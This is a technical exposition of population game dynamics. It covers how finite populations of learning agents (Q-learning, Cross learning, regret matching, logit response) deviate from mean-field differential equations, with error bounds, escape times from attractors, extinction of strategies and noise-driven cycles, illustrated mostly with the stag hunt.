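Hu and colleagues tested the competitive case on the five-population line of matching-pennies games, which has infinitely many Nash equilibria. They simulated 1,000 agents in each population with β = 10 and λ = 10, varied what population 3 initially believed about its two neighbours, and ran each setting 100 times. Initial disagreement changed the path of play, but population 3 always ended up playing heads half the time, as the unique quantal response equilibrium requires.

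### Other learning rules

Continuity equations also apply to learners who don't form beliefs about others. Hu, Leung and colleagues gave a general version in 2020. Let y be the list of numbers that an agent updates, such as its reward estimates or the probabilities in its mixed strategy, and suppose that

dy/dt = f(y, r, I, t),

where r is the agent's reward and I is any information that all agents share. If every agent uses the same f, if f is differentiable in y, and if agents with the same y receive the same reward, the density of agents satisfies

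∂p/∂t = −Σⱼ ∂(p fⱼ)/∂yⱼ.

This is a Fokker–Planck equation without the term for individual noise. The condition on rewards is restrictive, because two agents with identical estimates may choose different actions or meet different partners. The theorem replaces these chance events with their averages.

Hu, Leung and colleagues compared the equation with simulations of 1,000 agents, averaged over 100 runs, for Cross learning and two other rules:

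- **Q-learning** keeps an estimate of each action's reward, moves the estimate for the chosen action a fraction α of the way towards the latest reward, and plays a logit response to the estimates.
- **Infinitesimal gradient ascent** changes the mixed strategy in the direction that most increases its expected reward.

The predicted average play closely matched the simulations in five settings, including one in which agents decide whether to visit a bar and the crowding limit changes twice during the run. The comparison used only averages, so it tested the predicted shape of the density only indirectly.

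In one setting, which has the same incentives as the stag hunt, agents choose between Mac and Windows computers, and Mac is better by 3ψ − 1 when a share ψ of the population uses it. Starting from about 28% Mac users, populations using Cross learning or gradient ascent all switched to Windows, while Q-learners switched to Mac. Hu, Leung and colleagues suggest that Q-learning is less sensitive to initial conditions. A simpler explanation is that they set β = 2. At that value the game has only one quantal response equilibrium, in which about 98% use Mac, so the starting point could not have mattered in the long run. The randomness in choices at this β also explains why Q-learners in a public goods game defected only about 70% of the time, although the payoff from defecting was always 0.5 higher. With that payoff gap, the logit rule gives a 0.73 probability of defecting.

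Differences between agents shrink when the learning rule moves every agent toward the same value. Fictitious play does this, because the term x̄ − μ moves each agent's belief μ toward the population's average strategy x̄. Gradient ascent has no such term. With two actions, it changes every agent's probability of playing a given action by the same amount, so the differences remain until an agent's probability reaches 0 or 1.

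Under Cross learning, an agent's probability π of playing the first action changes at the rate π(1 − π)(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two actions. Every agent's log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)), therefore change at the same rate, r₁ − r₂, so the differences in log-odds between agents never change. In the stag hunt, agents who start with different mixed strategies can still all approach the same pure strategy. But in a game where agents prefer the less crowded action and are indifferent when the population is evenly split, half of the population can play the first action with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.8 forever.

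Hu, Hu and colleagues say that differences between agents generally remain under Q-learning, as under Cross learning. In the noise-free equation, however, all agents' estimates approach the same values if rewards settle down, because a logit learner never stops trying any action. This can be extremely slow. An agent with β = 10 who thinks one action is worse by 1 tries it about once in 22,000 rounds, so with α = 0.05 a mistaken estimate takes hundreds of thousands of rounds to correct. Random rewards also keep agents' estimates different, because with a constant α, recent rewards always continue to shift them.

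Regret matching behaves more like fictitious play. An agent's regret for an action is the average, over past rounds, of the payoff that action would have earned minus the expected payoff of the mixed strategy the agent used. Hu, Hu and colleagues study the smooth version, in which agents play a logit response to these regrets. They derive a continuity equation and find that the variance of regrets falls as 1/t².

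The derivation replaces each agent's own latest regret with the population mean, although agents with different strategies have different regrets. This doesn't affect the conclusion about behaviour, because the logit response depends only on differences between an agent's regrets for two actions. The payoff of the agent's own strategy cancels in each difference, leaving the same payoff gap for everyone. Agents are again averaging in a common observation, so their strategies converge. In the discrete rule as printed, they converge at once, because the average after the first round gives the initial regrets no weight. They would converge gradually only if the initial regrets had some weight, like λ in fictitious play.

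As disagreement fades, play approaches the replicator equation with forgetting, which also describes smooth Q-learning. Leonardos and co-authors had already proved that this equation converges in two classes of games. Hu, Hu and colleagues use those results to show that play converges to the unique quantal response equilibrium in weighted zero-sum networks, and to a connected set of such equilibria in weighted potential networks. In a weighted potential network, when an agent switches strategy, the change in a single function of everyone's strategies equals the agent's gain, up to a positive factor for each population. Unlike the coordination theorem for fictitious play, this result does not require a star-shaped network.

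Average play approached a quantal response equilibrium in all six simulated two-population games, each run 50 times with 100 agents per population and β = 1. In further simulations of the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors on larger networks with mostly local links and a few long-range ones, populations with a higher initial variance took longer to become uniform. The battle of the sexes, a coordination game in which each side prefers a different outcome, had three equilibria. Regrets that started in several separate clusters had merged by step 14, and where they merged determined which equilibrium the populations reached.

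## How closely does a finite population follow the equation over a fixed time?

The mean dynamic gives a single path from each starting state, but a finite population takes a slightly different path every time. Over a fixed period, the gap usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the population size, so a population 100 times as large has about a tenth of the error. Mathematicians have proved that the gap disappears as N goes to infinity for a wide range of revision rules. Their error bounds for a particular N are much looser than the 1/√N estimate because they allow for the worst case.

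Most of the examples below use a single population whose members play the stag hunt with each other. The share playing S is x, and a reviewing agent chooses S with probability f(x). If each agent reviews its strategy once per unit of time on average, the mean dynamic is dx/dt = F(x) = f(x) − x.

### The finite-time theorem

Benaïm and Weibull prove the standard result under these conditions:

- Every population has N agents. Once every 1/N units of time, one agent drawn at random from all the populations reviews its strategy.
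- The probability of each switch depends only on the current state, and not on N, the date or earlier states.
- The mean dynamic is Lipschitz. If two states differ by e, the rates of change F in those states differ by at most Λe, where the number Λ is the Lipschitz constant.

Start the finite population and the mean dynamic in the same state, and let D be the largest gap between them in any population share at any time up to T. For any ε > 0 there is then a positive number c such that

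Pr(D ≥ ε) ≤ 2d · exp(−ε²cN)

once N is large enough. Here d counts the shares that can vary independently, which is one fewer than the number of strategies in each population. A single population playing the stag hunt has d = 1, and two populations have d = 2. Benaïm and Weibull also show that the result survives if agents review at random times, each with its own alarm clock.

Thomas Kurtz had already proved in 1970 that a process moving in random jumps follows a differential equation over any fixed time if it meets three conditions. As N grows, its expected motion per unit of time must approach F(x) uniformly across states, the expected total length of its jumps per unit of time must stay bounded, and the part of that length due to large jumps must shrink to zero. *Differential Equation Approximations for Population Games using Elementary Probability* (Kara and Martins, 2023) traces how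 game theorists first proved special cases, beginning with Boylan's work on random matching, until Sandholm showed in 2003 that population games in general meet Kurtz's conditions. Kurtz's theorem gives no error bound for a particular N. Benaïm and Weibull added the exponential rate, which they also needed for their results on how long a population stays near an attractor.

### Why the theorem holds

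The proof separates the noise that enters the population from what the dynamics later do to it.

1. *Expected motion.* In state x, one review changes the shares by F(x)/N on average. The actual change is this amount plus a surprise, which has mean zero whatever happened before.
2. *Accumulated noise.* About TN reviews take place before time T, and each surprise has a length of at most (√2 + max|F|)/N. Positive and negative surprises largely cancel, as in a random walk, so their sum is typically of order √(T/N). The probability that any component of the sum exceeds a at some time before T is at most 2d · exp(−a²N/(2ΓT)), where Γ = (√2 + max|F|)².
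3. *Growth of errors.* A population that noise has pushed off course also has a different expected motion. A gap of size e changes this motion by at most Λe, so in the worst case the gap grows like a debt at interest rate Λ. Grönwall's inequality makes this precise: the gap at time T is at most e^(ΛT) times the accumulated noise, plus a term of order 1/N that comes from the size of single steps.
4. *Combination.* For large N, the gap stays below ε if the accumulated noise stays below ½εe^(−ΛT). Using this value for a in step 2 gives the theorem.

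The last step also gives a value for c:

c = e^(−2ΛT) / (8ΓT).

The theorem's c falls exponentially as T increases, although the theorem is worded as if one value worked for every T. The table shows the effect for logit agents with β = 1 playing the stag hunt, for whom Λ ≈ 0.69. It gives the population size at which the theorem guarantees a 95% chance of staying within 5 percentage points of the predicted path.

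| Time T | Agents required by the bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 150,000 |
| 5 | 180 million |
| 10 | 340 billion |

These numbers are far too high for this population. Step 3 assumes that gaps grow at rate Λ because the Lipschitz constant measures the size of the slope of F but not its sign. The gaps actually shrink, since the slope lies between −0.69 and −0.25 in every state, and a population with too many stag hunters therefore loses the excess.

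### When small errors do grow

With β = 10, gaps grow near the turning point of about 30.6%, which separates the paths to hare hunting from the paths to stag hunting. The slope of F there is about 5.4, so a small gap doubles in about an eighth of a time unit.

If 30% of the population hunts stag at the start, the equation leads to hare hunting. In a finite population, however, the first few reviews can push the share of stag hunters over the turning point, after which the population heads for stag hunting. If we approximate F by a straight line near the turning point, the chance of this is about 38% with 100 agents, 17% with 1,000 and 0.1% with 10,000.

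The theorem still applies, since the chance goes to zero as N grows. But how large N must be depends heavily on where the population starts, and averaging over repeated runs can hide the problem. With 1,000 agents, the average would settle near 17% stag hunters, although almost no run would end near that figure.

### The typical error near a stable state

Kara and Martins give a proof that uses only undergraduate probability. They bound the variance of the population state, use Markov's inequality to bound the chance of a large deviation at a series of checkpoints, and then show that too few agents review between checkpoints for the state to move far. Their bound on the probability of failure falls mainly as 1/N, much more slowly than Benaïm and Weibull's exponential bound. They present it as a teaching aid. For the stag hunt with β = 1, T = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound applies only above about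 31 million agents. The printed constants are too small, because the final step replaces ε by ε/6 but multiplies the main term by 9/4 instead of 36.

The variance calculation at the heart of their proof is more useful than the final bound. Kara and Martins show that the variance V of the state satisfies dV/dt ≤ 2/N + 2ΛV when agents review once per unit of time. The first term is an upper limit on new noise and the second is the worst-case growth of old noise. For a population with two strategies, we can replace both limits by approximate values:

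1. Stag hunters join at the rate N(1 − x)f(x) and leave at the rate Nx(1 − f(x)). Each switch changes x by 1/N, so new noise adds [(1 − x)f(x) + x(1 − f(x))]/N to the variance per unit of time.
2. Near a stable state f(x) = x, so this becomes 2x(1 − x)/N.
3. A small gap shrinks at the rate 1 − f′(x), where f′ is the slope of f. Its square, and so the variance, shrinks at twice that rate.
4. The variance settles where the gain equals the loss, at

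V ≈ x(1 − x) / (N(1 − f′(x))).

If agents ignore each other, f′ = 0 and this is the variance of the average of N independent choices. With x = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.05 for 100 agents and 0.005 for 10,000. If agents want to do what others do, f′ is positive and chance movements last longer. With f′ = 0.9, the standard deviation is about three times as large, or 0.016 for 10,000 agents. If agents prefer the less common strategy, f′ is negative and the population fluctuates less than it would if agents chose independently.

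Such slopes arise in a pure coordination game, where two partners each earn 1 if they follow the same convention and 0 if they don't. The state in which half the population follows each convention is a quantal response equilibrium. In that state f′ = β/2, so β = 1.8 gives f′ = 0.9.

At β = 2, f′ reaches 1 and the formula gives an infinite variance. The curvature of f, which the formula ignores, keeps the fluctuations finite, but they shrink only in proportion to N^(−1/4). The standard deviation is about 0.054 with 10,000 agents and 0.017 with a million. The usual 1/√N rule is therefore most misleading for populations close to a change in the number of equilibria.

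The same method works along a moving path if we recalculate the noise and the slope in each state. In the β = 1 stag hunt, starting from 30% stag hunters, the standard deviation peaks at about 0.8/√N and then falls to 0.55/√N. Fewer than 2,000 agents would therefore be enough for any of the three times in the table, whereas the general bound required up to 340 billion.

Grassi's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous–Time Finite State Space Games*, illustrates the 1/√N rule with simulations of a richer model. Each agent is a mobile device with a battery level and a policy for choosing its transmission power, and devices imitate policies that do better. Grassi simulated populations of 100 to 10,000 devices up to T = 5 and recorded the largest gap from the equation. Over ten sets of simulations, the gap scaled on average as N to the power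 −0.48, with a spread of 0.03. With 10,000 devices, the gap was about one percentage point.

Sandholm and Staudigl (2018), in *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, determine how fast the probability of a large error falls with N. Their result covers rules under which every strategy always has some chance of being chosen, such as logit response. Each path that differs from the mean dynamic has a rate I, and the probability that the population stays close to that path falls roughly as exp(−N × I). For agents who toss a fair coin at each review, the chance of being more than a small distance ε from one half at a given time eventually falls roughly as exp(−2ε²N). The constant in this exponent is 2, whereas the general proof gives c ≈ 0.00000025 for the same agents at T = 5.

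### Corrections of order 1/N

If f is curved, noise also moves the average slightly away from the mean dynamic, which uses the switching rate in the average state. As in moment closure, a second-order expansion corrects for this by adding ½f″V to the equation for the average, where f″ is the second derivative of f. Near a stable state the average therefore shifts by about

f″(x) · x(1 − x) / (2N(1 − f′(x))²).

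Adding this term gives a refined mean-field approximation. In the stag hunt with β = 1, the ordinary equation predicts 80.4% stag hunters in the long run. For a population of ten, the correction lowers this by 2.4 percentage points to 78.0%, which is close to the exact average of 77.8% that we can calculate from the chances of moving between neighbouring states.

The correction hardly matters for a single run. With 100 agents it is about a quarter of a percentage point, while the standard deviation is 5.5 points. Averaging over many runs makes the correction visible because it reduces the noise but not the correction.

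Payoffs can add another correction of the same order. Sandholm and Staudigl point out that if agents meet everyone except themselves, the payoff to strategy s is (Ax)ₛ + [(Ax)ₛ − Aₛₛ]/(N − 1), where Aₛₛ is the payoff when two agents who play s meet. If the ten stag and hare hunters in the last example also exclude themselves when judging which strategy to choose, the long-run average falls slightly further, to 77.6%.

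Benaïm and Weibull's theorem excludes switching probabilities that depend on the population size N, but Kurtz's theorem allows them as long as the dependence vanishes in large populations. A problem arises if agents make ever fewer mistakes as N grows, because β then rises and the Lipschitz constant grows with it. In the limit, agents choose exact best replies, for which no Lipschitz constant exists.

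### Exact best replies

Benaïm and Weibull note that their theorem does not quite cover exact best replies, because choices jump when the best strategy changes. Roth and Sandholm (2012) extend the approximation to such rules in *Stochastic Approximations with Constant Step Size and Differential Inclusions*.

A differential inclusion generalizes a differential equation by allowing a set of speeds in each state instead of just one. For best replies in the stag hunt, dx/dt is −x when x is below one third and 1 − x when x is above it. At exactly one third, dx/dt can take any value between −1/3 and 2/3, because agents are indifferent and may choose either strategy. Roth and Sandholm require the set of speeds to be nonempty, convex and bounded, and to contain the limits of the speeds in nearby states. They prove that, over any fixed time, the probability that the population stays close to some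 solution of the inclusion approaches one as the population grows.

This conclusion is weaker than the previous one, because there may be many solutions and the theorem does not determine which one the population follows. The theorem also gives no error bound for a particular N. Grönwall's inequality no longer helps, because two solutions can start from the same point and then separate.

Away from the threshold, a finite population playing exact best replies follows the equation closely. If 30% of a population of 1,000 hunts stag, every reviewing agent chooses H, and the share hunting stag falls as 0.3e^(−t), apart from the randomness in who reviews when. Such a population never switches to stag hunting, but logit agents with β = 10 do in about one run in six.

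At the threshold, small details of the model determine which of the many solutions a finite population can follow, as Roth and Sandholm show for a coordination game of this kind. If agents evaluate payoffs at the current population shares and keep their strategy when indifferent, a population that starts exactly at the threshold never moves. If the threshold isn't a possible state, as in the stag hunt when N is not a multiple of three, the population can't stay there.

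The result changes again if agents do not meet themselves. Suppose 100 of 300 agents hunt stag. A stag hunter has 99 stag hunters among 299 possible partners, just under a third, so H is better. A hare hunter has 100 among 299, just over a third, so S is better. The first agent to review therefore switches. With probability 2/3 that agent is a hare hunter, and everyone eventually hunts stag. Otherwise everyone eventually hunts hare. The probabilities are the same for 3 million agents with a million stag hunters, so the outcome is no more predictable in a larger population.

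Abrupt choices can also make a finite population fluctuate forever even when the continuum model settles down. In *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics*, Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2023) study populations that mix coordinators, who choose an action once enough others do, with anticoordinators, who choose it only while it is rare enough. Vaccination could work this way if some people wait for others to go first and some don't bother once coverage is high. In one simulated example, 40% of the population were anticoordinators and the rest were coordinators with five different thresholds. They ran it 100 times for each of several population sizes between 30 and 3,840. The gap between the highest and lowest long-run share choosing the action narrowed as the population grew and eventually closed. They also proved that the associated differential inclusion always converges to an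 equilibrium, so these fluctuations almost surely vanish as N goes to infinity.

### Correlated revisions and common shocks

The approximation still holds when agents revise at the same time, if few do so at once and they choose independently. In one of Roth and Sandholm's models of N agents, each agent has a 1/N chance of reviewing in each period of length 1/N. Several agents or none may review in a given period, but the accumulated noise still vanishes as N grows.

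Correlated choices cause larger deviations from the equation. Suppose agents review in random groups of K, and everyone in a group makes the same choice, perhaps because they all read the same recommendation. If each agent still reviews once per unit of time and each group is a small part of the population, the variance near a stable state is (K + 1)/2 times as large as with independent choices. In a population of 10,000 with x = 0.5 and f′ = 0, groups of 99 raise the standard deviation from 0.005 to 0.035, the same as in a population of 200 independent agents.

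If the groups grow in proportion to the population, the noise does not vanish as the population grows. With 10% of all agents following the same coin toss at each review, the standard deviation is about 0.115 even in an infinitely large population. Such groups violate both Kurtz's condition on large jumps and Roth and Sandholm's noise condition, that the sum of all surprises up to time T must vanish as N grows.

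A shock to everyone's payoffs has a similar effect even if agents respond to it independently. In the stag hunt with β = 10, a population that starts with 30% hunting stag would normally end up hunting hare. If good weather adds 0.2 to everyone's payoff from hunting stag, the probability of choosing stag rises from 0.27 to 0.73. After a tenth of a unit of time, the share of stag hunters has passed 34%, and the population will go on to hunt stag even if the weather then returns to normal.

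If the equation includes such a shock z, so that dx/dt = f(x, z) − x, a large population follows the solution for the actual history of z. Replacing z by its average would be a mistake in this example, because the population's long-run behaviour depends on whether the good weather arrived in time.

### Populations of different sizes

Benaïm and Weibull assume that all populations have the same size. The approximation still works if the sizes differ but grow in fixed proportions, with errors that depend mainly on the smallest populations. Much of this error can carry over to a large population that interacts with a small one.

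Suppose two populations play the pure coordination game with each other, and half of each follows each convention. Let a be the slope of one population's response to the other's share, which is 0.9 for β = 1.8. Repeating the variance calculation for both shares and their covariance gives

V₁ ≈ ¼ · [1/N₁ + a²(1/N₁ + 1/N₂) / (2(1 − a²))]

for the first population, and the same formula with N₁ and N₂ exchanged for the second.

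| Size of population 1 | Size of population 2 | Standard deviation in 1 | Standard deviation in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.073 | 0.088 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In the middle row, the individual noise of the million agents averages out almost completely, but they all respond to the same 100 partners, whose fluctuations act as a common shock. Adding agents to the first population would therefore not help, while increasing the second from 100 to 10,000 would reduce both standard deviations about tenfold.

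If one population stays small while the others grow, no deterministic equation describes the whole system, even in the limit. A million consumers who deal with five firms can follow a smooth path between the firms' decisions, but that path changes direction whenever a firm switches strategy. Modeling this system therefore requires a differential equation for the consumers and a random process for the firms.

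## When does a finite population leave the predicted path in the long run?

A finite population can follow the mean dynamic closely for a long time and still end up somewhere else. Suppose a single population plays the stag hunt, its members use logit response with β = 5, and everyone starts by hunting hare. The mean dynamic settles at 0.7% stag hunters and stays there forever. For a finite population, two statements are true:

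- For any fixed time T, the chance that the population has moved to stag hunting by time T goes to zero as N grows.
- For any fixed N, the population eventually does move to stag hunting, and in the long run it spends nearly all its time there.

The first statement holds time fixed as N grows, as the finite-time theorem does, while the second holds N fixed as time grows. We cannot predict from either what 50 agents will do over 1,000 units of time, because that depends on how quickly the waiting time grows with N. The table gives the average time until half the population hunts stag, calculated from the probabilities of moving between neighbouring states. Each agent reviews its strategy once per unit of time on average and excludes itself when judging payoffs.

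| Agents | Average time until half hunt stag |
|---|---|
| 10 | 220 |
| 20 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 1.8 million |
| 100 | 150 billion |

The waiting time grows roughly as exp(0.227N), so the mean dynamic approximates this population well as long as the logarithm of the elapsed time is far below 0.227N.

### How long a population stays near an attractor

Benaïm and Weibull prove that such exponential waiting times are typical of attractors. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states from which the mean dynamic leads to it. If the predicted path enters the basin, a large population will almost certainly come close to the attractor by some fixed time. The population then stays nearby for a time that grows at least exponentially with N.

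The proof applies the finite-time theorem again and again:

1. Choose a region around the attractor, inside its basin, that the mean dynamic never leaves. After one unit of time, every path that started in the region must be at least some distance δ inside its edge.
2. A population that stays within δ of the predicted path during that unit is back inside the region at the end, and never strays more than δ outside it.
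3. By the finite-time theorem, the chance of a larger deviation in any one unit is at most 2d · exp(−γN), where d is the number of independent shares and γ > 0 depends on δ but not on N.
4. Adding these chances shows that the population leaves by time t with probability at most 2d(t + 1) · exp(−γN). The average stay is at least exp(γN)/(4d) − 1.

Like the finite-time bound, the guaranteed rate is far too conservative. For the population in the table, the proof gives a γ of about one millionth, while the true exponent is 0.227.

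An attractor can be larger than the set of states where the population spends nearly all its time. Suppose a solution of the mean dynamic leaves a rest point, follows a loop and slowly returns to the same point. The whole loop can be an attractor, but a large population spends nearly all its time near the rest point because movement there is so slow. Benaïm and Weibull show that, until it escapes the attractor, a large population spends almost all its time near a subset called the minimal centre of attraction. This subset contains all the attractor's closed cycles and rest points, including unstable rest points, so the theorem alone does not show that a population avoids these points.

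### Imitation eventually leaves one strategy

In one case the mean dynamic is certain to fail eventually, however large the population. Benaïm and Weibull identify two conditions for this:

- Nobody ever switches to a strategy that no one in their population currently uses.
- Whenever a population uses several strategies, a user of any of them has some chance of abandoning it.

Under the first condition, a strategy that disappears never returns. Under the second, there is always some chance of a run of switches that eliminates a strategy. Since the number of states is finite, each population therefore ends with a single strategy and keeps it forever.

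In one example game, an agent earns 1 from a partner with the other strategy and 0 from a partner with the same one. Each agent copies a random member of the population at rate 1 − u, where u is the agent's own average payoff. The mean dynamic is the replicator equation, which leads to an even split from any state with both strategies present. A population of 10 that starts evenly split loses one of the strategies after about 270 units of time on average. This time roughly doubles with each added agent, reaching about 120,000 units with 20 agents and more than 10²⁸ with 100.

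The second condition excludes some imitation rules. Under pairwise proportional imitation based on exact average payoffs, nobody abandons the better strategy. When the population is evenly split, both strategies earn the same payoff, so the population never changes. The replicator equation fits both rules, so we cannot use it to determine whether a finite population will lose a strategy.

Nicole, Sollich and Galla (2016), in *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas*, make a similar point about learning with forgetting. They model a player's mind as a finite population of ideas, each standing for an action, in which successful ideas replace others. Rare ideas receive a bonus that reproduces the effect of forgetting. In the limit of infinitely many ideas, the model becomes the replicator equation with forgetting, whose attractors keep every action in use. But a finite population can still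 lose an idea for good, because new ideas arise only as copies of existing ones, whereas logit revisers can always choose an unused strategy again.

### Leaving an unstable state takes logarithmic time

Much faster failures occur near unstable states. If a population starts exactly at an unstable rest point, the mean dynamic keeps it there forever, while noise soon pushes a finite population away. Let r be the rate at which the equation magnifies small deviations. Nicole and colleagues derive the escape time as follows:

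1. Individual choices soon move the population a distance of order 1/√N from the rest point.
2. The dynamics multiply this distance by eʳᵗ over a time t.
3. The deviation becomes large when eʳᵗ is about √N, which happens at t ≈ ln(N)/(2r).

With r = 1, noise becomes visible after about 6.9 units of time in a population of one million and after about 13.8 in a population of one trillion, because squaring the population size only doubles the time. In the stag hunt with β = 10, r is about 5.4 at the turning point between hare and stag hunting, so a population of one million leaves the predicted path after about 1.3 units of time.

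This doesn't contradict the finite-time theorem, because the escape time grows without limit as N increases, though very slowly. If the population starts a fixed distance from the unstable state, the mean dynamic carries it away in a time that doesn't depend on N.

Escape times also vary between runs. *Tails of exit times from unstable equilibria on the line* (2018) obtains the same logarithmic law for a general one-dimensional equation with small noise and shows that the chance of a much longer delay falls exponentially with the length of the delay.

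### Neutral cycles lose strategies in a time proportional to N

In some games the mean dynamic neither corrects small deviations nor magnifies them. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006), in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, study a population version of rock–paper–scissors. Two random individuals meet, and the loser turns into a copy of the winner. If a, b and c are the shares of the three strategies, and a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the equations are

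da/dt = a(b − c), db/dt = b(c − a), dc/dt = c(a − b).

The product abc stays constant along a solution, so each starting state lies on a closed cycle around the centre, where all shares are one third. The population should go round this cycle forever.

In a finite population, each meeting moves the state slightly towards an inner or outer cycle, and nothing returns it to its original cycle. The distance from the centre changes like a random walk. Its square typically grows as t/N, so the population reaches the edge, where a strategy is extinct, after a time of order N. One of the two remaining strategies always beats the other, so soon only one is left.

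A population of N agents that starts at the centre loses its first strategy after about 0.62N units of time on average, where each agent reacts about once per unit. With 1,000 agents, this is 620 units, or nearly 60 turns of a small cycle. The constant 0.62 is partly empirical. Two simple estimates of the distance to the edge give 0.33N and 1.0N, and Reichenbach and colleagues use the average distance, which gives 0.62N, because it fits their simulations of 100 to 500 agents. The proportionality to N is better supported, since extinction probabilities for different population sizes fall on the same curve when plotted against t/N.

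They also compare the model with an experiment on three strains of *E. coli* bacteria, which beat each other in a cycle. In a well-mixed flask, two of the strains died out. This is weak evidence for the random-walk explanation, because a flask can hold billions of bacteria, and neutral drift would take billions of units of time to eliminate a strain. Cycles that gradually moved outwards could have done so much sooner.

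Small changes to the rules can make neutral cycles stable or unstable. *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models* (2010) summarises the effect on the time to extinction, which grows exponentially with N if coexistence is stable, as a power of N if it is neutral, and only as log N if it is unstable. Nicole and colleagues found the first two patterns in matching pennies with two populations of ideas. The time until each population had a single idea left grew in proportion to N when there was no forgetting, and roughly exponentially when there was moderate forgetting, which makes the mixed equilibrium stable.

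### Noise can sustain cycles that the equation lacks

A weakly stable state can produce persistent cycles even if no strategy dies out. *Predator-prey cycles from resonant amplification of demographic stochasticity* (McKane and Newman, 2005) simulated predators and prey in a system with room for 3,200 individuals. The deterministic equations predict oscillations that fade. The average of 500 runs followed this prediction almost exactly, but a typical single run kept oscillating strongly. The cycles were missing from the average because different runs peaked at different times.

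The mechanism resembles a swing given many small random pushes. Pushes in time with the swing's natural rhythm build up, while the others largely cancel out. In a population, the pushes are individual births, deaths or changes of strategy, and the mean dynamic sets the rhythm.

The cycles are larger when deviations decay more slowly under the equation. If deviations decay at rate a in a population of size N, their typical size is proportional to 1/√(aN). Reducing a from 1 to 0.01 makes the cycles ten times as large, and offsetting this would require a population 100 times as large.

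Rotation alone does not amplify the noise. When two populations of logit revisers play matching pennies, small deviations spiral back to the equilibrium, but a is 1 at every β, so each population's share of heads has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N, the same as if N agents tossed fair coins independently.

Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, found much larger cycles in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Pairs played ten rounds, and each agent always cooperated, always defected or used tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Playing tit-for-tat slightly reduced an agent's payoff, and agents occasionally changed strategy at random. For the chosen settings, the equation led to a stable mixture of the three strategies, but simulations with about 10,000 agents kept cycling. In one case the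 typical cycle lasted about 125 time units, so an observer who watched for only 20 or 30 could mistake a temporary rise in cooperation for a lasting one.

The cycles grow as the model's parameters approach a Hopf bifurcation, the point where a stable rest point becomes unstable and the equation itself may start to cycle. Bladon and colleagues compared four revision rules and found that the one closest to this point had the strongest cycles. They estimate that cycles can be as large as the strategy shares in populations of up to about 10,000. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes small fluctuations.

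The same effect can occur with only two learners. In Galla's *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (2009), two rock–paper–scissors players update their strategies after observing a batch of each other's moves. With enough forgetting and infinitely large batches, both approach the equilibrium of playing each action a third of the time, but with batches of ten moves they keep cycling around it. At Galla's settings, each update removes only about 0.8% of a deviation, so sampling errors from many past batches can build up.

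### A favoured strategy can die out while it is rare

Under the replicator equation, a strategy with an above-average payoff grows from any positive share, however small. But if only one agent uses it, that agent may switch away before anyone copies it.

Traulsen and Hauert calculate the chance that one agent's strategy takes over a population. Let γⱼ be the rate at which a strategy with j users loses one, divided by the rate at which it gains one. The chance is

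1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ_(N−1)).

If the strategy has no advantage, every γⱼ is 1 and its chance of taking over is 1/N. If every γⱼ equals the same γ below 1, that chance approaches 1 − γ as the population grows, so even in a large population the strategy dies out with probability close to γ.

This probability depends on details that the equation omits. For example, in the earlier game where agents earn 1 from a partner with the other strategy, they might copy a random member of their population at the rate K − u. In a large population where one agent plays A and the rest play B, the A-player earns 1 and the others earn almost nothing. The A-player switches at a rate of about K − 1, and others copy A at a total rate of about K. Strategy A dies out early with probability (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for K = 2 and 91% for K = 11, although the replicator equation is the same for both values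 of K. With ten initial A-players, the risk falls to about 0.1% for K = 2 but is still 39% for K = 11.

The finite-time theorem still holds because ten agents' share of the population goes to zero as N grows. In the limit, A starts with a share of zero, and the equation correctly keeps it there. If A instead starts with 1% of the population, the chance of early extinction goes to zero as N grows.

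*Escape from the boundary in Markov population processes* (2013) describes how a rare type that survives becomes numerous after a time of order log N, after which the population closely follows the deterministic path with a random delay. In the example, A grows at rate r = 1 while rare, so going from one agent to a substantial share of a million takes about ln(N)/r, or 14 units of time. Chance events among the first few copies can shorten or lengthen this time, and the population then stays ahead of or behind the deterministic path by that amount.

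### Which attractor does a population occupy most?

If every strategy always has some chance of being chosen, a finite population with several attractors eventually visits all of them. In the long run, it usually spends nearly all its time near the attractor that is hardest to leave relative to how hard it is to reach.

For logit agents in the stag hunt, we can calculate this directly. Over a very long time, the fraction of time that a population spends with a share x of stag hunters is roughly proportional to exp(N × W(x)), where

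W(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) + β(3x²/2 − x).

The first two terms reflect the number of ways to choose which agents hunt stag, which favours mixed states. The last term is β times the integral of stag's payoff advantage, 3x − 1, from a share of 0 to x.

With β = 5, W is about 0.007 at the hare attractor, −0.220 at the turning point and 2.5 at the stag attractor. To leave hare hunting, the population has to cross a dip of 0.227 in W, which gives the exponent in the waiting times above. To leave stag hunting, it has to cross a dip of 2.72. A population of ten agents is therefore unanimous for stag about 70 billion times as often as it is unanimous for hare.

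Benaïm and Weibull extend this comparison to games without such a formula by using each path's rate, which measures how quickly the path's probability falls as N grows. The radius of an attractor is the lowest rate of any path out of its basin. The co-radius is the highest rate needed to reach the attractor from any state outside the basin, taking the lowest-rate path from each state. If the radius exceeds the co-radius, a large population spends almost all its time near that attractor in the long run. The stag attractor meets this condition, with a radius of 2.72 and a co-radius of 0.227. In most games, however, these rates are hard to calculate.

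Economists had already developed a simpler method, stochastic stability. Sandholm and Staudigl describe the version that Kandori, Mailath and Rob introduced in 1993, in which agents nearly always play a best reply but occasionally choose a strategy at random. Since all mistakes are equally likely, the difficulty of a transition depends only on how many mistakes it requires. In the stag hunt, moving from hare to stag takes mistakes by about a third of the population, while moving back takes about two thirds, so as mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time hunting stag.

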